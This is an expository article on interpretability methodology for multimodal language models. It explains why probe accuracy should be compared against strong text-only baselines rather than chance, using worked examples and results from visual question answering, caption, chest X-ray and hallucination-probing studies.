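# Residualised probe accuracy and text-only baselines in multimodal interpretability

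## Probes, language priors and why chance is the wrong comparison

A multimodal language model takes images, video or sound together with text, and replies in text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such models, often want to know whether certain information from an image or recording reaches the model's internal computations. Their usual tool is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a label from the numbers the model computes while the model stays fixed. If the probe predicts the label well on new examples, researchers call the information decodable.

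A multimodal model receives a question along with the image, and its activations reflect both. A probe can therefore score well because the wording of the question reveals the label, even if the image contributed nothing. Papers often compare a probe's accuracy with chance, the accuracy expected from random guessing. Beating chance shows that the probe found information about the label, but not that the information came from the image. Determining that requires knowing how accurately the label can be predicted from the text alone.

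### From pixels and sound to hidden states

A language model works on a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model represents each one as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. An image has to take the same form before the model can use it. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) describes the three-part design that most current models share. A vision encoder, a separate neural network, computes a feature vector for each of M patches of the image. A projection layer converts those vectors to the length that the language model uses for words, producing what are called vision tokens. The language model then receives the M vision tokens, followed by the tokens of the question, as one sequence.

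Models process sound in much the same way. In the speech models that Billa (2026) examines in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, an audio encoder turns the waveform into vectors and a learned adapter maps them into the language model's space. A model that handles film typically processes both a sample of frames and the soundtrack this way.

The sequence passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector, called a hidden state, for every token. The information a hidden state can hold depends on its token's position. Attention carries information between positions, and in the usual design a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. So if the image comes before the question, the hidden state of the last vision token can hold information about the image but not the question. The last token of the prompt can draw on every image patch and every word.

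Researchers often probe that last state because the model produces the first word of its answer from it, so it should contain whatever information the model has extracted from the image that is relevant to the question. It also contains information about the question's wording, because the model needs the question to produce an answer.

### Training and scoring a probe

A researcher who wants to train a probe runs *n* items through the model. For each item she records the hidden state *h* at one chosen layer and position, together with the item's label *y*, which is 0 or 1. A logistic probe turns the hidden state into a probability:

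$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a single constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training searches for the *w* and *b* that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

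The sum grows when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. The last term keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred training items can fit their labels perfectly and learn nothing that carries over to new items.

The researcher scores the probe on items held back from training. The probe predicts 1 whenever *w·h + b* is above zero, and its accuracy is the share of held-back items it gets right. Billa's method is fairly typical. It takes hidden states from four points between the encoder's output and the final layer, averages them over the positions in the sequence, trains on 80% of the items and tests on the other 20%, and repeats this five times with different random seeds.

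A good probe score shows that information is decodable, but not that the model uses it. Billa calls information present if a probe can recover it and accessible if the model can use it in its output. In one experiment, a speech model named the speaker's emotion correctly 17.3% of the time, close to chance for six emotions. After light extra training on emotion, it was correct 61.8% of the time, while the accuracy of a probe on its hidden states had risen by only 7.5%. Much of the information must therefore have been present before the extra training.

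### A maroon shirt and a blue one

*Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds a test of false premises from 500 film clips. In one clip, a man in a dark suit faces a younger man in a maroon polo shirt while a woman in a red dress stands in a doorway. One question mentions the maroon shirt in passing and asks for the colour of the woman's dress. A second question is identical except for the word "blue" in place of "maroon". The correct response to the second question is to point out that the shirt isn't blue.

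A probe on the last prompt token might separate the true questions from the false ones across many pairs of this kind because the probed model compared the word "blue" with the shirt on the screen, and the mismatch left a trace in the hidden state. That would be an interesting finding about perception. But the probe may also have learned which words tend to appear in false questions. A language model wrote the true questions in this set from descriptions of the clips, then swapped in a wrong but plausible detail to make each false one. It may tend to write "maroon" when describing what is on screen and "blue" when it needs a substitute. If that habit runs through the dataset, the word "blue" is evidence of a false question even without the video, and the last hidden state carries information about the word whether or not the probed model compared it with the shirt.

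The clip is the same within each pair, so any difference between the two hidden states starts with the one changed word. The video can affect that difference only through how the model combines it with that word. This is a practical concern, because Nguyen and colleagues report that a classifier using weighted word counts, with no access to the clips, distinguishes true visual questions from false ones 73.4% of the time in a set where exactly half are false.

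### Dataset cues and world knowledge

The language prior is what a model or classifier can guess about the answer from the text, without the image or sound. It has two sources, which behave differently enough to name separately.

A dataset cue is a regularity in the wording of one particular dataset that happens to predict its labels. One example comes from VQA, for years a standard dataset for visual question answering, the task of answering free-form questions about photographs. The people who wrote its questions were looking at the photographs as they wrote. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) points out that people in that position only ask whether there is a clock tower when there is one. Questions that begin "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes" 98% of the time. This figure results from how the questions were collected rather than from how common clocks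 are, and it would disappear if someone collected them another way.

World knowledge is what the language model learned from its training text. When Goyal and colleagues asked annotators to find photographs that would change the answer to a question, the annotators had trouble with questions such as "What color is the banana?", which required a photograph of a banana that was not yellow. A model can guess the answer to this question from the text alone in any dataset, because most bananas are yellow.

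Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, measured the second source directly. Their models had to fill a blank in a caption. One caption has some women playing a game on a beach, and a language model will tend to supply volleyball. In the photograph the women are playing soccer, and it is the men who have the volleyball. For each item the researchers took the word *ŵ* that the model prefers when it gets the caption *x* alone, and compared its probability with that of the correct word *w\**:

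$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\hat{w} \mid x)}{P(\hat{w} \mid x) + P(w^{*} \mid x)}$$

A value near 1 means that the text pulls strongly towards the model's own guess. Across 2,839 items, higher values were associated with more wrong completions in all five models, even when the models were given the photograph. These associations could have other explanations, but the results of a further test are consistent with them. Fang and colleagues selected the items where the model kept its wrong text-only guess after getting the image, and asked simpler questions about them. On those items, Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, confirmed that the correct thing was in the picture 92.9% of the time, but rejected the misleading alternative only 16.1% of the time.

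The two sources need different tests. A word-count classifier can learn dataset cues from labelled examples, but it has no world knowledge about beaches. A language model without the image has that knowledge, but unless it is trained on the labels, it can't learn that "blue" marks a false question in this dataset. A probe on hidden states can use both sources, because it is trained on the dataset's labels and its inputs come from a model with extensive world knowledge.

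### How far text alone gets

Chance is the expected accuracy of guessing uniformly at random, which is 1/*K* for *K* possible labels. The majority rate is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. With two equally common labels, both are 50%. If 90 out of 100 yes/no questions have the answer "yes", chance is still 50% but the majority rate is 90%, so a probe with 85% accuracy beats chance but falls short of the majority rate. The majority rate is therefore the stricter comparison, but it is still a weak one because always guessing the same label ignores the question, which carries information about the answer.

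In the VQA dataset, the question alone can help predict the answer. Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a", without reading the rest, scores 87% on those questions by the dataset's own accuracy measure. Goyal and colleagues compared full models with a question-only model, which had a similar architecture to one of them but received no image. On the original dataset, the best model scored about 60%, the question-only model scored 48%, and always giving the most common answer scored 27%. The question-only model therefore achieved more than half of the best model's improvement over the most common answer.

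Balancing the answers across the whole dataset would not have fixed this, for a reason that also applies to probes. Even if exactly half of all answers were "yes", a question-only model could still learn that "Is there a clock" nearly always goes with "yes", while "Is the man standing" goes with "no" 69% of the time. The answer has to be uncertain even when the question is known. So for each question in the second version of VQA, the team looked for a similar photograph with a different answer. The question-only model's accuracy dropped to 43%, still well above the 24% from always giving the most common answer, partly because the annotators could not find a suitable second photograph for 22% of the questions.

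A few years later the same problem appeared in tests of compositionality, the ability to tell "a girl in white facing a man in black" from the same sentence with the colours swapped. These tests show a model an image with a correct caption and a subtly wrong one. Most of the models tested were versions of CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the tests on two programs that never receive the image, a grammar checker and a model that rates how plausible a sentence is. By choosing the caption with the higher score, these programs beat the best of 17 CLIP models on 9 out of 10 tasks. They could do so because the wrong captions had been produced by simple rules and included sentences such as "The grass is eating the horse".

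Hsieh and colleagues then built a replacement, also called SugarCrepe. ChatGPT wrote fluent wrong captions, people removed the ones that turned out to be true, and a final filtering step discarded items until neither the grammar checker nor the plausibility model had any advantage left. Other text-only models could still exploit the captions. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) found that a captioning model without the image picks the right caption 82.4% of the time, ahead of CLIP with the image. One remaining cue was length. Where the wrong caption adds an object to the right one, it is also longer, and LLaMA-13B, a general language model, scored 92% on those items when the researchers compared raw probabilities, which shrink with every extra word. The grammar checker from the filtering step averaged 52.7%, as intended, but another model from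 the same family reached 68.5%. A low score from one text-only model is therefore weak evidence that the text contains no usable cues.

Some newer multimodal systems also score below a text-only baseline. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Two of the systems were language models that received only the question. One of these, MedGemma-27B-text, got 55.3% right. Two systems that also received the X-ray scored lower, LLaVA-Med-7B with 47.9% and Mistral-Small-4-119B with 46.6%.

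The 55.3% is an average over blocks of questions with very different labels. MedGemma-27B-text answers "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about whether a finding is present, so it scores 91.8% on a block of 452 questions where the finding is always present. That is higher than the score of Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate multimodal system overall. On another block, with 650 "yes" and 750 "no" answers, the same tendency leaves it at 46.4%, worse than answering "no" every time. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" items. Any constant answer scores 50% on this measure. On the 1,976 questions that do depend on the X-ray, Gemma-4-26B's balanced accuracy is 10.4 points higher than the text-only model's, so the image does help, by an amount that can't be determined from the raw scores.

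The table compares the best reported system that uses the image with both baselines. For SugarCrepe, that system is the CLIP model in the 2025 follow-up. For the other datasets, guessing means always choosing the most common answer.

| Test | Guessing (%) | Text only (%) | With image (%) | Gain over guessing | Gain over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA, original | 27.4 | 48.2 | 60.4 | +33.0 | +12.2 |
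| VQA, rebalanced | 24.0 | 43.0 | 59.1 | +35.1 | +16.1 |
| SugarCrepe | 50.0 | 82.4 | 72.9 | +22.9 | −9.5 |
| Chest X-rays, all questions | 52.0 | 55.3 | 68.8 | +16.8 | +13.5 |

Some question sets are hard to answer without the image. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, collected 540 images from existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each, the hardest of them from the image alone. They then gave the questions to six open models without the images, and accuracy fell to between 1% and 9%. Even on the original benchmark questions, the same models scored only 5% to 9% without the image, compared with 40% to 69% with it. If text contributes that little, a chance baseline and a text-only baseline give nearly the same comparison.

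However, a model that declines to answer because the image is missing scores zero, even if the question's wording gives away the answer. In the chest X-ray study, Gemma-4-26B declined every question about the presence of a finding when the X-ray was missing, and MedGemma-27B-text asked for the image in 251 other cases. Counting those 251 as errors lowers MedGemma's score from 55.3% to 49.8%. The collapse that Singla and colleagues observed is good evidence that their models did not get their high scores by guessing, but weaker evidence that the text holds no clue. This matters for probes, which have access to the labels and might still find a clue in the text.

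### When chance will do, and when it will not

Chance is a sensible comparison where the text carries no information about the label. At the final layer of Ultravox, a speech model, Billa finds that a probe identifies the speaker at 22 times the chance rate. In Prismatic, a vision model, a probe picks the right object category out of 69 with an accuracy of 0.792, against 0.014 for chance. As long as the prompt does not change with the speaker, its wording cannot reveal who is talking. As a check on Ultravox, averaging over only the audio tokens gave nearly the same trends. The spoken words could still identify the speaker, since some of the recordings come from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings in which different people read different books. But with a result this far above chance and a label this unrelated to the prompt, a text baseline would probably change little.

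Kogilathota and colleagues used small three-layer neural networks as probes to predict, before a model produces any words, whether its answer will be a hallucination, meaning that it contradicts the facts of the image. They collected 10,000 image-question pairs from six benchmarks, had eight models answer them, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Only about one answer in ten was a hallucination, so a probe that always predicted "no hallucination" would have been right about 89% of the time. They therefore measured AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen sound answer. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, whatever the sizes of the classes.

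For seven of the eight models, a probe on the last question token at the final layer reaches an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.93. The paper compares this with the chance level of 0.5 and with two probes that have access to the image but not the question, one on the vision encoder's output and one on the last vision token. Both average about 0.69. The paper includes no classifier on the question text and no run with the image withheld. Kogilathota and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model combining image and question. But of the three probes, only the one on the last question token has access to the question's wording, which could matter a lot for this label. The hallucination rate ranges from under 6% in the safest domain to 46.9% for questions about video and the order of events. Questions about the order of events are worded very differently from requests to read a sign, so a text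 classifier could rank many of the items by risk without access to the images.

AUROC corrects for unequal class sizes but not for the text's contribution. In the chest X-ray study, MedGemma-27B-text has an AUROC of 0.588 over all the questions, although it never received an X-ray. Within a single finding, where every question is worded the same, its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that the excess over 0.5 came from differences between the findings.

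The hallucination results give mixed hints about how much the probe relies on the wording of the questions. Within attribute recognition (colours, counts, states and the like), the average AUROC on the last question token is still 0.863, so differences between domains cannot fully explain the probe's performance, although finer differences in wording might. But for three of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, Llama-3.2-Vision and Phi-4-VL, the probe already reaches 0.86 at the earliest decoder layer studied, where the model has had little opportunity to relate the question to the image. Training a classifier on the 10,000 questions and their labels, without the images, would show how much of the 0.9 AUROC the wording can account for.

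## Building the text-only baseline

A text-only baseline is the accuracy of a predictor that receives only the text of each item. The predictor can be as simple as a character count or as elaborate as the multimodal model run without the image. This section covers the predictors roughly in order of how much information they can extract from the text. Predictors that can extract more don't always score higher, so one baseline is rarely enough.

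### Surface counts

The simplest baseline uses a few numbers computed from each text. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) counts characters, words, digits, commas and capitalised words, and records whether the question names a year, which year, and whether it ends with a question mark. A logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, learns one weight for each number.

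Counts like these capture patterns in how a dataset was written, such as the longer wrong captions in SugarCrepe. They barely change when two questions differ in one word. Replacing "maroon" with "blue" leaves the word count unchanged and removes two characters. Length can also be useless across a whole dataset. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests, and prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.508, hardly better than guessing.

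Still, surface counts sometimes beat both word-count classifiers and probes. Kazei asked small language models factual questions and probed their hidden states just before the first word of the answer. On 153 questions about obscure facts, surface counts were 83.0% accurate at predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, compared with 80.5% for the best probe and 75.2% for a word-count classifier. Surface counts take seconds to compute, so there is no reason to leave them out.

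### Word and character counts

The standard text baseline is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, followed by logistic regression. TF-IDF turns each text into a long vector with one entry for every word in the training set. In the version that both Kazei and Tsatsos use, from the software library scikit-learn, a word *t* that occurs in question *q* gets the value

$$v_t(q) = \left(1 + \ln c_t(q)\right)\left(1 + \ln\frac{1+N}{1+n_t}\right), \qquad x_t(q) = \frac{v_t(q)}{\lVert v(q) \rVert}$$

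Here *c* is the number of times the word occurs in the question, *N* is the number of training questions and *n* is the number of those that contain the word. Words absent from the question get zero. The second factor gives rare words more weight than common ones, and the final division scales every vector to length 1.

Take the pair of questions about the maroon and blue shirts, with some invented counts. Suppose that 9 of 999 training questions contain "maroon" and 49 contain "blue". Each word occurs once in its own question, so the first factor is 1 and

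$$v_{\text{maroon}} = 1 + \ln\frac{1000}{10} = 5.61, \qquad v_{\text{blue}} = 1 + \ln\frac{1000}{50} = 4.00$$

The two questions share all their other words. If the squares of those words' values add up to 100, the two vectors have lengths of 11.46 and 10.77, and the scaled entries are 0.49 for "maroon" and 0.37 for "blue".

In a dataset built from such pairs, the shared words occur equally often in true and false questions, so their weights in the logistic regression should stay close to zero. Suppose that "maroon" turned up mostly in true questions and got a weight of −1.5, while "blue" turned up mostly in false ones and got +2. With all other weights at zero, the estimated probability that the question is false is

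$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.5 \times 0.49}} = 0.32 \;\text{ for maroon}, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-2 \times 0.37}} = 0.68 \;\text{ for blue}$$

The classifier gets both questions right without the clip. If neither colour had occurred in the training questions, the two vectors would be identical and the classifier would get exactly one of the questions right.

Character counts reduce this problem. They apply the same formula to short runs of letters instead of whole words, so "bluish" shares the run "blu" with "blue" even if "bluish" never occurred in training. Tsatsos tested this on XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe requests in which alarming words appear in both kinds. For example, "kill" appears in a safe question about a Python process and an unsafe one about a person. Runs of three to five characters gave the best baseline, with an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.679 for single words and 0.680 when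 pairs of neighbouring words were added. Probes on four base models still scored higher, between 0.878 and 0.931, but a comparison with single words alone would have overstated their margin by about 0.05.

Counts of single words ignore word order. A linear classifier trained on them gives each word one fixed weight, so it can't learn that "blue" suggests a false question about shirts but a true one about the sky. It also has no information about how words relate in meaning, so what it learns about "maroon" does not carry over to "crimson".

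### Sentence embeddings

A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a text into one vector, called an embedding, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. The researcher keeps the encoder fixed and trains a logistic regression on the embeddings. This baseline handles topics and paraphrases well. It can also treat "crimson" much like "maroon", even if "crimson" never appeared in the regression's training data.

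The same property makes it weak on questions that differ by one word. Two questions about the same man, the same woman and the same doorway mean nearly the same thing, so their embeddings lie close together. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity *s*, the distance is

$$d = \sqrt{2 - 2s}$$

In the example above, the two word-count vectors have a similarity of 0.81 and so lie 0.62 apart. If the embeddings of the same questions have a similarity of 0.98, they lie only 0.2 apart. The classifier needs a weight vector at least as long as the desired gap between the two questions' scores divided by the distance between their vectors. Training penalises the squared length of the weights, so the minimum penalty for separating this pair is about nine times higher with the embeddings. The classifier will tend to use larger differences between texts instead, such as their topics, but in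 a paired dataset the topic does not predict the label. Weakening the penalty allows larger weights, but it also lets the classifier fit noise. A word-count vector avoids the problem because each word has its own entry.

Embeddings are competitive where items differ in more than a word. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed language models for whether a user's request requires outside information, processing of that information, or an action that changes something. They trained on 1,600 requests and also wrote 220 deceptive ones with misleading wording. In one of these, the user states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a live inventory lookup, but the answer is in the question. The table shows accuracy on the deceptive requests for Llama 3.1 8B, with each request scored only on the label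 it was designed to disguise. The last column pools all 220 and is calculated from the other three.

| Input to the classifier | Outside information (%) | Processing (%) | Action (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 61.0 | 44.3 | 79.5 | 61.8 |
| Words and characters | 64.9 | 44.3 | 76.7 | 62.3 |
| Sentence embeddings | 55.8 | 55.7 | 75.3 | 62.3 |
| Hidden states (probe) | 72.7 | 67.1 | 97.3 | 79.1 |

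Each of the three text baselines is the best on a different label, although their values in the last column are similar. On the processing label, the probe beats word counts by 22.9 points and embeddings by 11.4. Using the best baseline for each label would cut the probe's overall margin from 16.8 to 12.3 points.

Llama 3.1 8B receives only text, so its hidden states can't contain anything that isn't in the request. A margin over the simpler methods therefore means that the model extracted something from the text that they could not. With a multimodal model, the researcher wants the margin to reflect the image, but if the baseline extracts less from the text than the model does, the difference will look like information from the image.

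### A text model trained on the labels

One way to narrow that gap is to fine-tune a language model, which means continuing its training on the dataset's questions and labels. Unlike a classifier on fixed embeddings, the model can adapt its internal features to a single decisive word. It can also combine cues and draw on world knowledge. However, fine-tuning needs more data and computation, and with only a few hundred items the model may fit the training set but generalise poorly to new items.

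Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, turned this into a test for visual benchmarks, the Test-set Stress-Test. They split a benchmark's questions into five folds. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with no access to images, on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four folds, and scored it on the fifth. After five rounds, every question had a score from a model that had not trained on it. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model gives to the correct option. For numerical questions, the score gives partial credit for close answers.

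Each question *x* has a bias score, *s(x)*, and a high value means the question is probably answerable from the text. The average of *s(x)* over all questions is the benchmark's score. Brown and colleagues also scored the same model before fine-tuning. The gain from fine-tuning reflects dataset cues rather than world knowledge the model already had.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
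|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (photographs) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (academic subjects), multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with the largest gains generate their questions from templates. Over half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2. CV-Bench has 64 questions about whether a set of books or another object is closer, and the books are closer in 60 of them. On MMMU, by contrast, fine-tuning barely changed the score, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, which suggests that it used world knowledge.

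The comparison between MMStar and VSI-Bench matters most for probes. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B's text-only score was 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, which would suggest that the two benchmarks are about equally safe from text shortcuts. Fine-tuning raised the score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar. A probe can learn the same cues as the fine-tuned model, so a model's text-only score before fine-tuning is too lenient a baseline for a probe.

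The size of these gains depends on how answers are scored. On CV-Bench, many of the untrained model's answers began with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave those answers the credit expected from guessing. Counting them as wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 to about 18.4 points. On MMMU, the gain is −0.7 points measured by the probability of the correct option and +5.4 points measured by accuracy.

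The bias scores are also less stable than the benchmark averages. Brown and colleagues built a second, faster version of the test using a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on hand-made features such as the average size of each type of object. The two versions flagged largely different questions, so a low *s(x)* from one of them is weak evidence that a question is free of cues. High scores are more useful. When the researchers repeatedly removed the questions with the highest random-forest scores within each question type of VSI-Bench, until 54% were gone, a video model's advantage over the same model without vision rose to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, compared with about 12 when they removed as many questions at random.

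### The language-only counterpart

Developers usually build a multimodal model by attaching a vision encoder to a finished language model and training the combination further. The original language model is therefore a natural baseline. The researcher gives it the same questions, records hidden states at the same layers and positions, and trains the same kind of probe. The language model handles language about as well as the multimodal model, and its hidden states usually have the same number of dimensions, so neither probe has more capacity to overfit.

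This baseline doesn't isolate the effect of the image, because further training also changes how the multimodal model represents text. A probe might score higher on the multimodal model for that reason alone. In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) tested whether this happens by comparing Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5-VL, and Mistral Nemo with Pixtral, on text alone. The texts were short programs, with their lines shuffled, that draw up to eight rectangles and trapeziums. At each of six layers, they trained linear probes to predict how many shapes of each kind the program would draw.

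The probes did about equally well on the multimodal models and their language-only counterparts. In a second test, Singh and colleagues trained two linear maps, one from the hidden states and one from a separate vision network's output for the drawn image, to match each program with its own image in a batch of 256. The two kinds of model again performed similarly, as they did with ordinary photographs and their captions.

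Another useful control was a language model with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its hidden states still depend on the words it receives. A probe on those states measures how much of the label can be recovered from a scrambled version of the text in a vector of the same size. All the probes on trained models clearly outperformed this control.

These results support using the language-only counterpart to approximate how the multimodal model handles text, at least for these two pairs of models. However, they come from a narrow range of tasks, and further training can have larger effects. Tsatsos compared four base models with eight language models that developers had trained from them. Probes trained on the eight later models all scored higher than probes trained on their base models, by 0.003 to 0.052 in AUROC, although no images were involved. If a multimodal model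 outperforms its language-only counterpart by a similar amount, the difference might therefore have nothing to do with the image.

### Withholding the image

The no-image control avoids this by using the same multimodal model with the same weights. The researcher runs it on the questions with the image, video or sound withheld, then trains a new probe of the same type on the hidden states from the same layer. In principle, this control captures everything the model extracts from the text, so any additional accuracy with the full input is due to the image, video or sound.

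A missing image complicates the baseline because it is itself an unusual input. A question about a woman's dress, for example, presupposes a clip. Without one, the model may be about to decline or ask for it, as happened in the chest X-ray study, rather than answer, and this affects the hidden state. In Kazei's study of Qwen3-1.7B, a classifier using only the two directions in which the hidden states varied most could tell upcoming refusals from wrong answers with 86.9% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for always guessing the more common class. Whether the model is about to refuse is evidently one of the larger differences between hidden states.

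If most states in the no-image run mainly reflect that the model is about to ask for the image, they may carry less detail about the question. The control would then score too low, and the margin attributed to the image would include information that was already in the text. If a fine-tuned text model beats the no-image control, the control has missed information in the text.

Two common alternatives to leaving the image out are using a blank image and pairing each question with a random image from another item. A blank image keeps the number of vision tokens and the positions of the words unchanged, but a grey rectangle is unusual input, and the model may respond to it as such. A random image is ordinary input and carries no information about the label, but the questions now describe things that aren't there. With a random film clip, for example, "maroon" and "blue" will usually both be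 wrong. Running more than one of these versions is worthwhile because they disturb the model in different ways, so agreement between them makes it less likely that the disturbance explains the result.

A researcher has to retrain the probe for whichever version she chooses. A probe trained on states with the image may fail on states without it simply because all the scores have shifted. Tsatsos found such shifts between two sets of prompts. A cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second set.

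### Why the strongest baseline sets the bar

Suppose that the best possible predictor, given only the text, would reach an accuracy of *A\**. Nobody knows this number. Each baseline *j* gives an accuracy *A<sub>j</sub>* that, apart from sampling error, can't be higher than *A\**. The margin over any baseline is therefore at least as large as the margin over the best possible one:

$$A_{\text{probe}} - \max_j A_j \;\ge\; A_{\text{probe}} - A^{*}$$

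The highest-scoring text baseline comes closest to the quantity of interest, and a weaker one only adds to the probe's margin over the baseline. In the film-clip study, the two text baselines scored 73.4% and 66.8%, so choosing the lower one would add 6.6 points to that margin.

Kazei applies this rule throughout. The study examines confabulation (confident wrong answers) and defines the value added by the hidden state as the probe's peak accuracy across layers minus the accuracy of the strongest of four baselines. The baselines use word counts, surface counts, surface counts plus the subject area, and all of that plus the category of the question (well known, obscure or too recent for the model). An annotator assigned the category, so the last baseline uses more than the text and is stricter than a text-only one. The results for Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions and subsets of them show how much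 the rule matters.

| What the probe predicts | Majority rate (%) | Strongest baseline (%) | Probe (%) | Gain over majority | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +16.2 | +7.4 |
| Correct answer, all questions | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +12.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct answer, older facts only | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +32.1 | +3.0 |
| Correct answer, obscure older facts only | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | +13.8 | −2.5 |

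The clearest result against the strongest baseline is that a probe can tell a coming refusal from a coming wrong answer. The probe that predicts correct answers about older facts looks most impressive against the majority rate, but it beats the strongest baseline by 3 points, which is within the variation between folds. The conclusion also depends on the model. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the probe for correct answers beat the strongest baseline by 24.9 points with Llama 3.2 3B and by 4.4 with Qwen3-1.7B.

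### Rules for a fair comparison

The margin between the probe and the text baseline is meaningful only if both are trained and tested under the same conditions. Most importantly, both must use the same folds, and the folds must keep related items together, which is called grouped cross-validation. If questions about one clip appear in both the training and test sets, the probe may identify the clip from the model's hidden states and reuse what it learned about it. The text baseline can do this only as far as the wording identifies the clip, so the leak may well favour the probe.

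Pairs of nearly identical questions with opposite labels can bring a text baseline below 50% when the pairs are split between the training and test sets. Suppose the maroon question is in the training set, labelled true, and the blue one is in the test set. The classifier has learned to associate "dress", "doorway" and the other shared words with true questions, so they push its prediction for the blue question towards the wrong answer. The artificially low baseline then inflates the margin.

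Grouping by clip is not enough if the same or nearly the same question appears with several clips. The remedy is to link any two items that share a clip or a wording and put all items connected by these links, directly or indirectly, in the same fold. In the text-only studies, Choo and colleagues kept all eight requests written for one scenario on the same side of the split, and Tsatsos tested each classifier on types of prompt it had not trained on. Kazei's questions come from 21 templated files, but the folds are not grouped, which Kazei lists as a limitation.

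The effect of grouping depends on the dataset and the classifier. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about the same VSI-Bench scene together, the random forest's score fell from 43.0 to 38.8, while the gain from fine-tuning the language model fell only from 17.9 to 17.0. On CV-Bench, grouping by image lowered the random forest's score by 0.4 points.

The second condition is that the baseline and the probe are tuned with equal effort. A researcher who tries a probe at 29 layers with five penalty strengths has 145 chances of a lucky result, while a baseline with default settings has one. Kazei notes that comparing the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines produces a slightly positive margin even when the hidden states add nothing. Choosing the layer without using the test items removes this advantage. Choo and colleagues chose theirs on separate validation data, and Tsatsos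 used only the training groups of each fold. The baseline's own settings, such as the penalty strength and the length of the character runs, should be searched to a comparable extent.

Both sides of the comparison also need the same class ratio and metric, since changing the scoring rule turns the MMMU result above from a small loss into a gain of 5.4 points. To rule out effects of unequal classes, Kazei repeatedly drew random subsets with equal numbers of each label and refitted the probe and all four baselines on each subset.

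Finally, the probe and the baseline must be scored on the same items. Qwen3-1.7B refused only questions about recent events. When Kazei restricted the comparison between refusals and wrong answers to those questions, the probe's accuracy dropped from 89.4% to 87.0%, but the strongest baseline dropped further, from 82.0% to 77.4%. The margin therefore rose from 7.4 to 9.6 points. Comparing the probe's score on the full set with the baseline's score on the restricted set would have given 12 points, which is not the margin on either set. Such mismatches arise easily in multimodal work, for example when clips that fail to load are missing from the probe's data but not from the text baseline's.

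A baseline can also be unfairly strong. If any of its features uses the labels of the test items, it will score higher than the text alone allows and hide the image's real contribution. Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the labels of the held-out fold and recomputing the features. Any feature whose values change depends on those labels.

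## Measuring what hidden states add to the text

A researcher with a text-only baseline can use it in two ways. She can subtract its score from the probe's score to get the margin, or she can train a probe on the text features and hidden states together and measure how much better it predicts the label than the text features alone. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh et al., 2021) proposed this joint comparison and showed that it can lead to different conclusions from subtraction. The difference is easiest to see on a scale that accounts for the probes' confidence.

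### Usable information

Accuracy depends only on which label a probe rates as more likely. Log loss also depends on how likely. For one item, it is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, 0.15 bits for 0.9 and 3.3 bits for 0.1. Let *V* be the family of probes that the researcher allows, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains about the label *y* after observing an input *x* is the lowest average log loss that any probe *f* in the family can achieve:

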